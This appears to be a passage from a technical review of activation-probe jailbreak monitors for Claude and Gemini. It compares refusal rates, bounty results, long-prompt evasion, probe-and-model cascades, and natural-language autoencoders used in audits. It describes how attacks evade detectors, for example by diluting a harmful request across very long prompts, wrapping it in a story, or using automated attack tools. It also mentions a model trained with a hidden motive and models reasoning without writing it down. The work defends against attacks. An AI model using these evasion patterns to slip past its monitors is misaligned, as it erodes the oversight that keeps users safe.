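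Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate in a month-long shadow deployment, a trial in which a system scores real traffic alongside the existing safeguards. They contrast it with the 0.38% published for Anthropic's first such system. Their version of that older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The probe therefore saved computation but did not reduce refusals compared with the cascade it replaced. The 0.05% includes any real attacks the system caught, so it isn't a false-positive rate, and it doesn't measure how many attacks got through.

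Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. This was the lowest discovery rate of the four systems, but the comparison rests on a single find. If the final system were no harder to break than the first, a result this favourable would still occur about 15% of the time. No participant got the final system to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model.

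Bounty participants' failure to find a universal jailbreak also doesn't mean that none exists. Participants found none for the cascade of two text classifiers either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues report no similar attempt by experts against the version with a probe. They also found that bugs in the surrounding software could create working jailbreaks regardless of how accurate the classifiers were.

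Anthropic has since built an automated attack system for this kind of testing, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It compared the system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September 2026. The goal was for the system to match or exceed the combined findings of all the bounty participants, and Anthropic marked that goal complete in October. Attackers with similar tools might therefore get further than the participants in the earlier tests did.

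### Gemini probes and very long prompts

Cunningham and colleagues cut their offline test exchanges to 20,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues wanted probes that would also work on prompts of up to a million tokens, where a harmful request may take up only a few dozen of them. They trained the probes on 3,175 mostly short prompts and read Gemini 2.5 Flash's hidden states at one middle layer. For the long tests, they surrounded short requests with whole code repositories, which made the harmless prompts average over 900,000 tokens.

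A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99.1% of the long attacks in this test. Averaging dilutes the scores of harmful tokens in a long prompt. If 50 harmful tokens score 10 and all the others score −1, the average is 4.5 in a 100-token prompt but about −1 in a 900,000-token prompt.

An attention probe learns which tokens to emphasise. It first passes each hidden state through a small neural network to get a vector $y_j$. Each of its $H$ heads then has one learned vector $q_h$ for choosing tokens and another, $v_h$, for scoring them:

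$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}.$$

Long prompts also dilute the weight an attention probe gives to harmful tokens. If each of 50 harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they get 98% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 5% in a 900,000-token one. The attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks.

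The team's MultiMax probe takes each head's highest score instead, so extra harmless text cannot pull the result down:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\, (v_h \cdot y_j).$$

But each extra token gives a probe another chance to raise a false alarm. One MultiMax probe missed 0.4% of long attacks and flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, while a version with more heads flagged 82% of those harmless prompts.

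The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. As with the smoothing in the Claude probe, one odd token usually has less effect, but a short harmful passage can still raise the score. The probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts also solved the problem, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training it took 22 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best ones, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The two they studied further both resembled MultiMax.

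### Comparison with prompted language models

The alternative to a probe was a Gemini model instructed to judge each user's prompt. The table shows the percentage of attacks each method missed and the percentage of harmless prompts it flagged. The probes' training data contained no jailbreaks. The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks retold as stories missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
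|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 2.21 |
| Selected probe | 8.6 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Averaging linear probe | 13.7 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe, MultiMax scoring | 8.4 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 21.93 |

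Kramár and colleagues conclude that every method missed at least 1% of known jailbreaks, although the probe in the last row missed only 0.8%. That probe also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts, so no operator could use it at that threshold. The test counts an attack as successful if it gets past the detector, whether or not Gemini would have given a harmful answer. The team checked for harmful answers only with the attacks retold as stories.

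The known jailbreaks apply published methods to the short attacks, so the underlying requests are the same. The averaging probe missed five times as many of these requests once they were jailbroken, while the selected probe missed fewer. Both probes read the same layer of the same model, so the attacks' internal route cannot by itself explain the difference. How each probe combines tokens and where its threshold is set must matter too. The selected probe might also have responded to the jailbreak wrappers rather than the harm inside them. Testing it on harmless requests in the same wrappers would show whether it did.

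The selected probe did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on known jailbreaks and much worse on stories, so each could compensate for the other's weakness. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* states in one passage that a probe closely related to the selected one outperforms all the language models, but that probe's weighted error of 2.50% is higher than the errors of Flash and Pro. The probes' clear advantage is that they cost over 10,000 times less than the language models.

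Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe and Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the rest to Flash. Consulting Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either method alone, and a cheaper setting still had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The exact ordering is uncertain because the error bars are wide and the team tried the thresholds on the test data. Unlike the Claude system, this design can flag a prompt on the probe's score alone, which saves computation but means that the probe's most confident mistakes go unchecked.

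The work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets, and unlike Anthropic, the team gives no flag rate for live traffic.

### How these probes differ from a refusal direction

These systems don't show that a monitor can safely rely on one direction for refusal. The table compares the two developers' probes with the direction that Arditi and colleagues computed.

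| | Refusal direction | Claude probe | Selected Gemini probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training label | harmful or harmless prompt | harmful or harmless exchange | cyberattack request or harmless prompt |
| Selection | power to start and stop refusals | few successful attacks at a fixed refusal rate | low weighted error |
| Training data | 128 prompts of each kind | a synthetic set of exchanges | 3,175 prompts |
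| Layers read | one | all | one |
| Tokens read | one, after the prompt | all, including the answer | all in the prompt |
| Form | projection on one vector | linear, with smoothing | small neural network with ten attention heads |
| Scope | refusal in general | weapons of mass destruction | cyber misuse |

The Claude probe is linear, so even in the much larger space of all layers together, it also measures a single direction and ignores movement perpendicular to it. It is harder to evade than a refusal probe at the end of the prompt, though, because the attacker has to keep the score low through the whole answer, while the model writes the harmful content, rather than change only one state.

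The training labels matter more, because they determine what a probe learns to detect. An attack that suppresses refusal lowers the signal that a refusal probe measures. The Claude probe is instead trained to treat an exchange that ends in a weapons recipe as harmful, whichever internal route produced the recipe. The Gemini probe likewise learns to recognise harmful requests, whether or not the model is about to refuse them.

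Neither team tested a refusal or harmfulness direction on the same attacks, so we don't know how much each difference contributes. The Claude probe did worse with fewer layers, which suggests that a single layer loses some information, but the smaller probes used the same labels and tokens, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of changing those. Cunningham and colleagues also don't break their results down by attack family. They tested on red-teamers whose exchanges were not in the training data, but these people could have used attack methods that were. The red-teamers also worked through an ordinary interface, without access to the hidden states, so the test doesn't cover attacks that optimise directly against the probe.

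### Turning activations into text

A probe can only detect what its labels describe. Anthropic has also developed a method that needs no labels for harm, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, set out in detail. It uses two altered copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, takes a hidden state $h$ and writes a short explanation $z$. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that explanation and tries to recover the original state, $\hat h(z)$. Training rewards explanations that make the recovery accurate:

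$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

The FVE measures what fraction of the variation between states the explanations capture. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average state $\bar h$, and 1 if it recovers every state exactly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

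This objective favours whatever varies most between states, which may not be what a monitor needs. If a harmfulness direction carried 1% of the variation, an explanation could leave it out and lose only 0.01 of its score. The explanations can also include false details. One mentioned a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt, which was about a rabbit. The general themes are usually right, and claims that recur over neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

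Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes using written explanations of a model's hidden states to audit models, not to catch jailbreaks. In one test, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive that Anthropic had trained into a model. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with these explanations and less than 3% of the time without them. Each hidden state takes hundreds of tokens to explain. At 300 tokens each, explaining every token of a 1,000-token exchange would require generating 300,000 more tokens. In May 2026, Anthropic considered this too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training. An operator could explain only the tokens that a probe scores highly, but would then miss whatever the probe missed.

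Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that improving, evaluating and deploying activation monitors has become more urgent, because newer models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The work Lindsey describes mainly targets misconduct by the model itself that its written reasoning doesn't reveal. A jailbreak monitor's results are easier to confirm, because the user's prompt and the model's answer are both available to read.
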